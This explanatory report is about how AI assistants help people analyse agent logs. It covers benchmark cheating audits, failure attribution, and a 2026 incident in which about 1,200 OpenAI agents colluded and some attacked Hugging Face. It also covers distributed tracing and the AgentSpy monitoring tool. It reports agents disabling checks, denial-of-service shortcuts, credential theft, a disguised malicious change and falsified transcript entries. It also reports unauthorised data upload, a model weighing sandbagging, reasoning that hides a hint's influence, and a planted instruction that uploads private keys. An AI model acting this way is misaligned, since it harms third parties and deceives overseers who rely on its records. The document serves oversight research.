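Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, using nine models, for about $40,000. They then used Docent, with GPT-5 as the reader, to analyze 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks. One of the four was an earlier run of the airline test. The test's official scaffold, the software that supplies a model with its prompts and tools, showed the agent a few worked examples. The Docent analysis revealed that some of these examples were tasks from the test itself, so the agents had seen some of the answers. The team had to throw out the results, after spending about $1,000 on the runs. Nobody would have found the mistake from the scores, because they would just have looked like good results.

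For three other benchmarks, the researchers compared how often GPT-5 flagged a problem in failed runs and in successful ones. SciCode asks agents to program scientific methods, CORE-Bench to reproduce the results of research papers, and AssistantBench to find information on the web. An agent's environment is the software and websites it has to work with.

| Benchmark | Problem flagged | Failed runs | Successful runs |
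|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode | Error in using a tool | 97.7% | 100% |
| CORE-Bench | Final answer broke an instruction | 62.8% | 28.1% |
| CORE-Bench | Obstacle in the environment | 40.3% | 10.6% |
| AssistantBench | Obstacle in the environment | 56.4% | 2.3% |

Every successful SciCode run contained a tool error, as did 98 per cent of the failed runs. An assistant that read only the failed runs could truthfully report the 98 per cent figure, and most readers would conclude that tool errors caused the failures. In the manager's case, the assistant should read some of the 3,400 jobs that went well before it explains the 600 that didn't.

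Much of the gap in the AssistantBench row comes from the rubric, so the row is weaker evidence than it looks. The rubric flagged an obstacle only when a run ended without a final answer, and a run with no answer can hardly succeed. The CORE-Bench figures are more informative, but they show only that obstacles and failures occur together, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. To find out whether an agent would have succeeded without the obstacle, they would have had to save its state at that point, correct the error and run it again, which they couldn't afford.

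Kapoor and colleagues also checked some of GPT-5's flags by hand. Precision was 87 per cent on 49 AssistantBench runs flagged for breaking instructions, and 100 per cent on 31 CORE-Bench runs flagged because the agent had checked its own work. It was 94 per cent on a third set of 36 runs, though the paper is inconsistent about which benchmark they came from. The samples are small. Even if the true precision were 91 per cent, all 31 flags in a sample that size would be correct about one time in twenty. GPT-5 also flagged broken instructions in two thirds of failed AssistantBench runs, and high precision is easier to achieve when a behaviour is that common. They did not measure recall because looking for missed cases in such long transcripts was too hard.

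CAISI searched for cheating, which was much rarer. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the search, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a test is meant to measure and how it works in practice. They report successful cheating in 0.3 per cent of Cybench logs. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, 0.1 per cent of logs contained solutions copied from newer versions of the code, and 0.2 per cent contained solutions that passed the tests without a real repair. In one of these, according to CAISI, the model o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made a check fail, but it disabled the check instead. The highest rate, 4.8 per cent, came from CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench, where agents have to exploit a particular security flaw. In one case, GPT-4o sent a server endless random data until the server stopped responding, instead of exploiting the flaw.

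People confirmed every successful case, so the list should contain few false alarms. The tool may have missed others, which is why Hamin and Edelman present the rates as lower bounds. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none guessed right. An assistant would therefore give a very different answer if asked how often agents try to cheat rather than how often they succeed.

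Some of the cheating broke no rule the agents had been given. CAISI's old instructions did not forbid looking up Cybench solutions online or require agents to use the specified flaw on CVE-Bench. CAISI has since clarified the instructions, which also reduced the tool's false alarms. Agents inside a company often work from vaguer instructions than these, so when an assistant reports a violation, the manager should check what the agent had been told.

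### Which agent, and which step?

A problem that appears often in failed runs may not have caused the failures, and only an experiment can show whether it did. Transluce ran one in 2025 after using Docent to examine a cybersecurity benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues report that installing some missing Python packages raised performance by 10 per cent, so the lack of software had caused some of the failures.

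When a run with several agents fails, the assistant also has to work out whose mistake caused the failure. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tests this with records of failed runs. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, explains that the benchmark treats finding the responsible agent and finding the decisive step as separate tasks. The step is much harder to find. In a run with five agents that take 40 steps each, a random guess picks the right agent 20 per cent of the time and the right step 0.5 per cent of the time.

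The question of which step caused an error may not have a single right answer. Suppose the Norwegian report now counts some orders twice. B's command is an obvious candidate because it switched off the duplicate check. But A had told B to "fix it" without saying that the check had to stay on, and a better instruction might also have prevented the error. Someone who wants to repair B's permissions and someone who wants to improve A's instructions could reasonably name different steps.

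Newer methods try to narrow the search before they identify the cause of a failure. RAFFLES, one of those in the survey, has a model propose an explanation, then evaluates and refines it over several rounds. FAMAS runs the same task repeatedly and looks for actions that occur mainly in the failed runs. If agents switch off the check in nine of ten failed runs and one of ten successful ones, switching it off may have caused the failures. It could also be a symptom, since agents may switch off the check only when the file is already faulty.

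DoVer tests a suspected cause of failure by changing the relevant message or plan, rerunning the rest of the work and checking whether the outcome improves. A related tool, SymTrace, keeps everything before the change fixed so that differences in earlier steps can't affect the comparison. Both tools need several reruns and a system that can safely repeat its work. If the agents would succeed on half of their reruns without the change, one success after it is very weak evidence, but five in a row would happen by chance only about 3 per cent of the time.

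## What happened when investigators questioned AI about more than a thousand agents?

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit security flaws by launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Perhaps a third of the exercises have no solution under the rules. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and worked together to look for ways to cheat. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

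Two groups then used AI assistants to find out what had happened. Hugging Face studied the attack as its target and was pleased with the results. Investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' transcripts at OpenAI and were left worried.

### Hours instead of days at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff then used AI assistants to analyze the attacker's full action log of more than 17,000 events. The assistants reconstructed the timeline, listed the passwords and access keys the attacker touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

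That is the company's own estimate, and its disclosure gives no count of the assistants' errors. But the claim is plausible because the job was fairly small. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later technical timeline that covers about 17,600 actions. At a minute per action, eight people could have reviewed them all in a working week. Hugging Face could also compare the attacker's actions with a second source, its own platform logs. If an assistant reported that the attacker had used a certain key, staff could look for the matching log entry.

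For this analysis, Hugging Face staff first sent the log to leading commercial models, which run on their developers' servers. Those models' safety filters blocked the material because they couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the exposed keys inside the company. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one.

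The investigators at OpenAI ran into the same obstacle. They could proceed only after OpenAI gave them a version of its model GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters for hacking material. Outsiders without such an arrangement might have been unable to question the records.

Hugging Face's log showed what the attacker did but little about who was attacking or why. The disclosure describes one autonomous agent system run by an unknown model and gives no indication that hundreds of agents had worked together against their developer's wishes. Someone had to read the agents' transcripts to learn their reasons.

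### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Three were factual questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, and whether the exercises encouraged the misconduct. The other four were about what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they worked together, and whether they hid their actions. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site over three visits. By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board.

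The message board held fewer distinct items than the second figure, because about 87 per cent of its entries were pieces of files that agents had cut into hundreds or thousands of parts to post. Simple text-matching rules, written with AI help, identified most of these pieces. That left a little over 70,000 distinct messages and files.

The investigators' assistants were agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and many of them directed further layers of agents. They carried out twelve sweeps of the full collection. In each sweep, the model read every transcript one context window at a time (the text it can take in at once). It listed the entries that showed a particular behaviour, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. An assistant then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the others, examined some transcripts more closely, and wrote up its conclusions. One sweep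 looked for attacks on Hugging Face and produced the figure of about 700 attackers. Others looked for messages sent outside the main board, attempts to deceive people, and agents helping others without benefit to themselves.

AI could read the transcripts fast enough. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. If the transcripts contained 3.9 billion tokens, as estimated earlier, AI could read them all once in about ten minutes at the higher limit.

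The investigation was expensive by the standards of log analysis. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used roughly $400,000 of API credits, which pay for access to a company's models. OpenAI supplied the credits for free. That comes to about $300 per transcript, not counting the time of the investigators or the OpenAI staff who collected data and answered questions. Paying people to read everything would have cost far more, but few organisations could spend $400,000 on every serious incident.

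The investigators' own reading time was scarcer. Their assistants reduced the records to well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was still too much for the team to read. At two minutes a page, one person would need 33 hours to read a thousand pages once, or nearly a quarter of the team's 144 working hours on site. Many of the pages were also hard to follow, and their important findings were hard to pick out. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to take in much of the final analysis from three of the twelve sweeps, the ones on joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks.

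### How the story changed

The investigators' picture of the incident shifted with each visit, partly because OpenAI gave them more records each time.

| Visit | Transcripts | Main advance |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | A first, tentative account |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Types of message, how the agents' conventions developed, and how they reasoned about ethics |
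| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The main coordinator, the large projects and the falsified records |

OpenAI had collected the 285 transcripts used on the second visit by searching for signs of the break-in. To see how much was missing, the investigators had an assistant take 100 random messages from the board and look for their authors in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages were about Hugging Face, and the assistant found authors for three of those.

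OpenAI then searched more thoroughly for the same 15 and found six, so the assistant had missed half of the matches. OpenAI also ran a larger version of the test, with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. It traced a quarter of them and, allowing for missed matches, estimated that the set contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. For two visits, then, the investigators had been trying to explain the attack without most of the relevant transcripts, which no assistant could have quoted.

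Accurate quotations can support a wrong account, as one mistake from this period shows. The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in agents' messages and reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues first took it for a phase in one of the agents' large projects. On the third visit, they learned that it was a name. The agent that started the message board had named itself after its exercise, PhaseOne, and a second agent with the same exercise and a much larger budget had taken a similar name.

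The second agent was a key organiser. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to it. A reader who takes PHASEONE for a phase sees a crowd of agents moving through a plan, and has no reason to ask what the agent with that name was trying to achieve. Opening the messages would have confirmed that the word was there, but a reader would have needed the surrounding transcripts to learn that it was a name.

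The investigators also discovered the falsified records late. Some transcripts showed a different command from the one the agent had run. An early sweep for deception missed this. During the third visit, the investigators followed up on the early sweep's results, found some examples and wrote a new sweep for tampering. Further analysis identified at least 96 transcripts with falsified entries, about 7 per cent of the collection.

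That figure is probably too low, because the investigators knew of cases that the new sweep had missed, including one in the transcript of the agent that started the board. In their summary, Wijk and colleagues say the falsifications they saw were tests that were easy to notice. They can't rule out subtler ones, which would by design be harder to find.

The agents did not alter their recorded reasoning, which helped the investigators. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra says the investigators could see agents thinking about faking a command just before an entry that made no sense. The agents were trying to fool the program that graded the exercises and seldom showed interest in fooling people. Agents trying to mislead investigators would have had good reason to hide their reasoning too.

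It is hard to tell how much better data and better questions each contributed to the late progress. Greenblatt links the change to the more complete collection. But the investigators also discovered the tampering by reviewing the results of an earlier sweep, and they wrote the successful sweep only after they knew what to look for.

### Which answers could they check?

Before relying on the larger collection, the investigators repeated their coverage test on it. They took 100 random messages posted between 7 and 13 July and told an assistant to search exhaustively for the action that produced each one, trying other methods if the first search failed. The assistant found the action for 93.

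With a sample of 100, the true share could be anywhere from about 86 to 97 per cent. For most of the remaining messages, the assistant could identify a likely author in the collection. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their collection produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. They think the transcripts capture only a bit over 90 per cent of it, because many have short gaps and some end too early.

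This is a better test than most available to people who question logs. The messages came from the board, not from the transcripts, so a missing transcript would show up as a message with no author. A person can also check a match quickly by opening the transcript and looking for the message. However, the test covered only the main board. The agents also communicated elsewhere, though the investigators' sweeps suggest they did so much less.

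The investigators had a similarly good check on times. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so assistants helped build a method for estimating this from moments when an agent had looked up the time. The investigators hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and compared it with the estimate. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours out. The test overstates how accurate the method is in real use, because known times tend to cluster and the estimates are weakest where there are few of them. Even so, it showed the investigators roughly how far to trust their timeline.

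The investigators had nothing comparable for questions of motive. An assistant read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour and tagged each agent's reasons for joining. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer, the program that grades the exercises, and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60 per cent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent. Because most agents were tagged with both motives, these percentages depend heavily on how the assistant chose between them. Wijk and colleagues say that the motives were often ambiguous and that they had no time to inspect the tags carefully.

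The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, which changed the public account of the attack. The technology newsletter Platformer acknowledged that it had misunderstood the motive until the investigation came out. Evidence beyond the tags also supports the investigators' conclusion. Within about four hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of the exercises, so they had little reason to break into a company to steal the answers. They then spent days trying to make their answers look honestly earned, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check.

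Wording affected other results too. One sweep found that at least 20 per cent of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates with looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer, were around 50 per cent. Both figures could be right, but readers would get very different impressions of the agents if they saw only one, depending on which it was.

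### What the assistants got wrong

Some errors were ones a careless junior analyst might make. One assistant left out a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third searched the whole collection for anything interesting and found real examples of agents in conflict with each other, but many of its claims did not hold up when someone checked them. The search for agents that considered warning a human returned ten cases, of which three to six were genuine.

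The investigators also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. The assistant's write-up did not plainly describe this as malicious and deceptive.

The investigators asked a second assistant to review the case. It replied that the first assistant might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from the message board and, as far as the agent knew, might also have had the project owner's approval. But the board's "approval" came from other agents taking part in the attack, so the review made the account worse. The review was also not very independent, because both assistants ran on the same model.

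Wijk and colleagues worry that this habit led their assistants to make the agents' deception seem more innocent, and their teamwork more impressive, than they were. An essay in the newsletter Contraptions, written partly by AI, goes further and argues that the agents' dramatic story about themselves passed through the assistants into the investigators' report, and from there to the public. The essay is right to question the selection of examples, since assistants chose most of the passages that the investigators read. But words such as "collective" and "sacrifice" appear in the agents' own messages, which the report quotes directly.

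The assistant ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the incident, so the investigators were asking a model to report on misconduct in which copies of it had taken part. They did not catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. The novelist Robin Sloan points out that a sneaky model could read everything and report that it had found nothing. He adds that people who ask a model get answers only to the questions they already had, and miss the new ones they would have come up with by reading the documents themselves.

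The investigators read many of the board's messages and selected parts of many transcripts. But for some of the episodes they describe, they could not read enough of the transcript to confirm what an assistant had told them. Better instructions reduced the assistants' errors somewhat. Wijk and colleagues still think a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of them.

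Wijk and colleagues conclude that a similar investigation would have been impossible without AI in the time they had, but they also say that "we had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent in practice". Six days of assisted work produced an account with a tested timeline, known coverage and many original quotations, which is much more than three people could have produced by hand. But some of the account's interpretations depend on reports from assistants that the investigators themselves call unreliable, and readers have few ways to tell how many of those interpretations are wrong. The investigators say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

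### Is the problem growing faster than the help?

Greenblatt did most of the transcript analysis. In a post on X, reproduced by the Code/X Archive, he says he half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", after "slop", slang for low-quality AI output. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) also reports the joke. He also claims that incidents like this one seem to be getting harder to understand faster than improvements in AI can compensate.

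Greenblatt says the assistants were about as capable as the agents they studied, and that this was not enough. One reason is the amount of text. An assistant that could take in a million tokens at once would see only about 1/3,900 of the estimated total. It would have to send other assistants to read the rest, and he suspects AI systems have trouble getting useful analysis out of the agents they direct. The human investigators had the same difficulty with their assistants.

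Greenblatt also lists four things that made this investigation easier than future ones may be:

- The agents reasoned and communicated in ordinary language. Future models may do most of their reasoning in internal calculations that nobody can read as text.
- The incident was huge, but future ones could be larger, for example if teams of agents run whole companies.
- The agents were not much more capable than people in general, although they may have been better at a few narrow tasks.
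- The investigators had no strong reason to expect their assistants to sabotage the work.

The first of these matters most for understanding agents by questioning their logs. The agents' reasoning helped expose the falsified commands and provided most of the evidence about motives. Without it, the investigators would have been closer to Hugging Face's position, with a record of actions but little to explain them.

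Greenblatt's account of this investigation is strong evidence because he did the work himself. His claim about the trend has less support, because it compares two rates of change and he gives no measurements of either. Some of the difficulty also came from incomplete records, which a company could prevent by handing over all of them on the first day. Hugging Face's experience suggests that assistants can already keep up with an attack when the questions are narrower and there is a second set of logs to check against.

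Testers could measure half of the claim by giving the same 1,300 transcripts to each new generation of assistants. They could record how long a small team takes to identify the main coordinator and the falsified commands, how much it spends, and how many false claims it accepts. They would have to use models trained before August 2026, or change the names and details in the transcripts, since newer models may have been trained on the investigators' report.

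## What do logs fail to show?

In the Hugging Face case, some transcripts were missing and agents had falsified others. But even a complete and accurate record can leave out the cause of a failure. Engineers who run large websites had this problem long before AI agents existed. By 2010, a single Google search could involve thousands of machines, and when a search was slow, engineers had to work out which machine was causing the delay.

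### Following one request through many machines

Engineers work from telemetry, the records that software produces as it runs. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the main kinds. Metrics are measurements over time, such as a server's memory use or error rate. Logs, in the engineers' narrower sense, are timestamped lines of text. Traces link the calls that services make to handle one request.

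Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010), in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*, explain how Google built its traces. Each request gets a trace identifier, a practically unique number that travels with every call from one service to the next. Each piece of work, known as a span, also has its own number and the number of its parent, the span that asked for it. Software can then gather all the records that share a trace identifier and arrange them in a tree. Here is an invented example, with times in milliseconds:

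| Span | Parent | Work | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Answer the user's search | 0 | 180 |
| 2 | 1 | Check the spelling | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | Search the web index | 5 | 170 |
| 4 | 3 | Read the first part of the index | 10 | 40 |
| 5 | 3 | Read the second part of the index | 10 | 165 |

Span 5 delayed the whole search. Without a trace, an engineer would have to guess, and Sigelman and colleagues say that even Google's most experienced engineers routinely guessed wrong.

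The identifier has to be passed on at every handover. Google built this into a few shared libraries through which nearly all its programs communicated, but 73 applications still needed manual changes. Agents often hand over work in messages and shared files, which carry no identifier unless somebody adds one, so the investigators at OpenAI had to have an assistant search the transcripts to find out who had written messages.

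### Why engineers keep only some traces

When Google traced every request in a web search cluster, the average response time rose by 16 per cent. Tracing one request in 1,024 caused no measurable delay, so Google started at that rate. Even then, its systems produced more than a terabyte of trace data a day.

Sigelman and colleagues argue that busy services lose little by this, because any pattern worth noticing will occur thousands of times. Rarer faults can easily escape. Suppose a company traces one request in 1,000 at random, and a fault affects 200 requests. The chance that none of them has a trace is

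0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82, or 82 per cent.

Google began to replace the fixed rate with a target number of traces per unit of time, so that services with less traffic would trace a larger share of their requests.

Companies can usually afford to keep every agent transcript. The 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents reportedly wrote on the Navier–Stokes problem come to about half a terabyte, less than Google's sampled traces took up in a day. Sampling matters more when people or assistants read the transcripts than when companies store them.

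### Complete records without a cause

Span 5 might have been slow only because other requests were ahead of it in a queue. Those requests have their own traces, so span 5's trace shows where the delay occurred but not why. Sigelman and colleagues list this among Dapper's limitations. They also describe programs that save work from several requests and do it all at once, which can make one request seem responsible for the whole batch.

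Logs also may not show the order of events on different machines, because each machine timestamps records with its own clock. Suppose machine A sends a request at 10.000 seconds and receives the reply at 10.050, while machine B logs the request arriving at 9.990 and the reply leaving at 10.020. Neither message can arrive before it is sent, so B's clock must be between 10 and 30 milliseconds behind A's. Google's tools use this method to narrow the error, but some uncertainty remains. In this example, events on the two machines that happened within 20 milliseconds of each other may be impossible to put in order.

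Sometimes the faulty component records no errors. In one of Bi and colleagues' test cases, an online shop's inventory service became unreachable, and requests to it fell from about 1,450 a minute to none. The errors appeared instead in the shopping cart service, which kept trying to connect. One statistical method ranked 373 measurements by how sharply they had risen, and the inventory service's request count came second to last.

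### The Amazon outage of October 2025

A system can also fail when each of its programs follows its instructions. On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, started an outage of about 15 hours that affected thousands of websites and apps. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the software that maintains internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

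A program called the Planner regularly writes plans that list the addresses to use. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. Each copy checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied.

| Step | What happened | Why it looked normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One Enactor started to apply a plan but ran into long delays. | Its plan had passed the check. |
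| 2 | The Planner wrote many newer plans. | It does this all the time. |
| 3 | A second Enactor quickly applied one of the newer plans everywhere. | This plan was newer too. |
| 4 | The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the newer plan with its old one. | It had already done its check. |
| 5 | The second Enactor deleted old plans, including the one now in use. | It always clears out old plans. |

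The main address then no longer led to any server, and the Enactors could not repair it. Programmers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. AWS doesn't discuss its logs, but none of these steps needed to produce an error message. A reader would recognize step 4 as a mistake in a log only if they knew that a plan must still be the newest when an Enactor applies it. The software did not enforce that rule, so it would not have logged the violation.

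AWS engineers traced the problem to the address records within 50 minutes. Recovery took much longer, partly because the system that manages AWS's servers had built up a backlog it couldn't clear, and AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, automatic health checks failed on some working machines because network settings had not yet reached newly started servers. The checks alternated between failing and passing, and took working machines out of service. An assistant asked which machines were broken that morning could have cited the failed checks accurately and still listed some machines that worked.

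The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* points out that AWS's summary did not explain why recovery took so long. The technology site The Register blamed the departure of experienced staff. Server logs could not show whether that was the cause.

### What happens inside a tool call

Agents often run scripts that do many things, but a transcript may contain only the command that started the script. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that observes the agent from outside. It runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, for instance to open a file or connect to another computer. The recording covers every program the agent starts and any that those programs start.

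In one example, an agent has to find fake references in a bibliography, using a folder of instructions and scripts. An attacker has added an instruction to "refresh the metadata cache" by running a script that actually uploads the user's private login keys.

| Question | Agent's transcript | System calls |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent run? | The cache script | The cache script |
| What did the script do? | Finished successfully | Opened a private key and connected to an unknown server |
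| Why did the agent run it? | The instructions said to | No information |

An assistant with only the transcript could truthfully report that the agent had refreshed the cache without errors. An outside record would also have helped expose the falsified commands in the Hugging Face case, if the agents could not alter it.

Bühler and colleagues tested AgentSpy on five such attacks, each of a different kind, running each one five times. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs, and AgentSpy's rules caught 14 of those. The rules raised no false alarms in the other seven runs or in 25 runs without an attack. All four misses came from the same attack, which added an outside address to the settings of a code project. The agent could later have sent code to that address, but it never did. The change broke none of the rules because it was inside the folder where the agent was allowed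 to work, and whether such a change is dangerous depends on the job.

In a separate experiment, Bühler and colleagues looked at 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent had passed every test in all three runs. In 16 of these, the agent had done something unrelated to the task in at least one run, such as contacting an irrelevant website. In six, it had read the files that contained the tests. A pass mark can therefore miss such actions. The researchers didn't count how many of them a reader of the transcripts would have found, so the experiment doesn't measure how much transcripts miss.

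Logs of system calls show what an agent did, but not why. Bühler and colleagues mention a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent uploaded data to a public website without permission. The agent already had the correct data and made the upload only to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. From the system calls alone, the upload would look much like a deliberate leak.

### How far can recorded reasoning be trusted?

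Logs may not show why a model acted. The model's recorded reasoning is the obvious place to look, but Bühler and colleagues note that some companies supply it only in encrypted form. Even when people can read the reasoning, it may omit what led to the action. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning usually didn't mention the hint. In those cases, anyone reading the log would have found a plausible argument for the answer and no sign that a hint had changed it.

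Reasoning can also contain motives that the agent doesn't act on. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which OpenAI's model o3 considered deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities, then gave an honest answer. An assistant that looked only for suspicious thoughts would have reported an attempt to deceive the testers.

Assistants may also invent reasons. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, gave a model the correct cause of a software failure and had it reconstruct the evidence. They warn that a model given the answer can build a chain of evidence that would not have singled out that answer on its own. An assistant that has to explain why agent B switched off the duplicate check is in a similar position, because it starts from what B did and needs only to find a reason that fits.

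B's reasoning might mention only the missing orders, even if a deadline had more influence. In the earlier test of the manager's forecasts, an agent switched off a check in 16 of 20 runs with an 08:00 deadline. If that happened in only three of 20 runs without the deadline, the deadline clearly mattered, even if the agents' reasoning never mentioned it. Recorded reasoning is still a good source of suspicions to test. It is probably more reliable for long plans than for small influences like a hint, because a model would struggle to carry out a long plan without writing some of it down.

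Wang and colleagues conclude from their survey that detailed logs may not provide enough evidence. They list permissions among the things an agent log can contain. Without these, the log can show that B switched off the check but not whether B was allowed to. They also caution that entries in the same format may mean different things. For example, "success" might mean that a command ran, or that somebody checked the result. Kirgis and colleagues add that an agent's instructions can come from several places, including the company that supplies the model, so it may be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw.

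### How well does AI find causes in software records?

Software failures offer a useful test of assistants because researchers often know the true cause. Early results were poor. Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) contains 335 failures from three business systems, with 68 gigabytes of telemetry. Models had to identify details such as the faulty component, the time of the failure and the reason for it. In January 2025 the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 11 per cent of the cases completely right.

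Gopal and Krishnan report that the strongest system published since then scored between 34 and 47 per cent, depending on which of three datasets was used. Without a file of rules about faults in those systems, it scored only 10 to 16 per cent. In their own experiment, a model derived rules from failures with known causes in one installation. When they supplied those rules for a second, similar installation, the share of completely correct answers rose from 14 to 36 per cent. Much of what the models had lacked was knowledge of how particular faults show up in that system, which the records of a single failure don't provide.

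Scores on newer tests are much higher, although the question is easier. Bi and colleagues gave models 90 failures and asked only for the faulty component. The best result was 88.9 per cent, from GPT-6.1 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Diagnosing each failure cost about 26 cents and took less than five minutes. Agents that chose what to read did better than those with a partly fixed procedure. In the inventory case, one fixed procedure never looked at the logs, and the agent wrongly blamed the shopping cart.

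With a weaker model, GPT-6 Luna, Codex scored 62, 69 and 76 per cent in three attempts at the same 90 failures. For about a third of the failures, it succeeded in some attempts but not in others. Asking such a model the same question twice is an easy way to check how far to trust it.

An assistant can also name the right component without being able to explain the failure. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), the best agents named the root cause in nearly 80 per cent of cases, but agents were much better at listing the affected components than at showing how the fault had spread between them. Most also became less accurate as the chain of causes grew longer. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a finding from OpenRCA's successor that a large share of correct answers were not properly grounded in the evidence. A manager who checked only whether such an assistant had named the right component would trust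 its explanations too much.

The 88.9 per cent also applies only to failures that left evidence. Bi and colleagues screened 542 cases before choosing their 90, and rejected 56 because neither a model nor an automatic check could find any sign of the known fault. Both may have missed some signs, but real incidents are not screened this way. They rejected another 69 because the period before the fault was not clean. Every method in their test could compare the failure with a normal period just before it, so an agent could tell that the inventory service should have been receiving 1,450 requests a minute. When an agent does a job for the first time, there is no normal period to compare with, and an assistant reading its log is much less likely to notice a missing step.

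## How can people ask about a problem they have not imagined?

A manager can overlook a missing step as easily as an assistant can, and then she won't ask about it. After the trouble with the Norwegian orders, she asks her assistant every week whether any agent has switched off a check. The assistant runs a sweep and correctly answers that none has. Meanwhile, whenever a shop sends the same file twice, some agents add a digit to the order numbers so that the duplicate check lets the second copy through. The reports therefore still count some orders twice, even though every check is on.

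The renumbering is an unknown unknown, a problem that the person asking has not thought of and so does not ask about. The assistant looked only for what she asked about. Its answer reassured her, so she is less likely to find the problem than if she had never asked.

Yanai and Lercher (2020) tested a version of this by giving students invented figures on people's weight and daily steps. Some students were given specific hypotheses to test and then asked if they could conclude anything else. The others were asked only what they concluded. Anybody who plotted the data saw a waving gorilla. The odds of finding it were 4.8 times as high among the students without hypotheses, but the study had only 33 students, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) reply in *The data-hypothesis relationship* that nobody looks at data without some hypothesis,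 so the real danger is a bad hypothesis.

### Searchers who cannot say what they lack

Information scientists have studied a milder form of the problem. In *ASK for Information Retrieval*, Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) argue that people search because they notice a gap in what they know (an "anomalous state of knowledge", or ASK), but usually can't specify what would fill it. Most search systems of the time looked for the document most similar to the request, which assumes people can describe the document they need. But a request mostly expresses what they don't know. Of 35 people in the study, only two had needs that seemed to the researchers to suit this kind of search.

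Their remedy was to interview people about the problem behind the request. The manager could tell her assistant that the sales reports have been running 3 per cent above the bank receipts and that she has to sign them on Friday. This would tell the assistant much more than a question about checks. But Belkin's searchers knew that something was missing, while a manager who has never compared the reports with the receipts knows of no problem to describe.

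### The lawyers who thought they had found 75 per cent

Even people who know what they are looking for can badly misjudge how much of it they have found. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) studied two lawyers defending a large company. Their database held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. The lawyers made 51 requests, which two paralegals turned into keyword searches. The lawyers read the results and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. A request was finished only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied, which meant believing that the searches had found more than 75 per cent of the relevant documents.

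Blair and Maron measured the results for 40 of the requests. On average, 79 per cent of the documents found were relevant, but the searches found only 20 per cent of the relevant documents in the database. For individual requests, that second figure ranged from 2.8 to 78.7 per cent. At the average rates, a lawyer who received 100 documents would have had 79 relevant ones and no idea that another 316 were still in the database.

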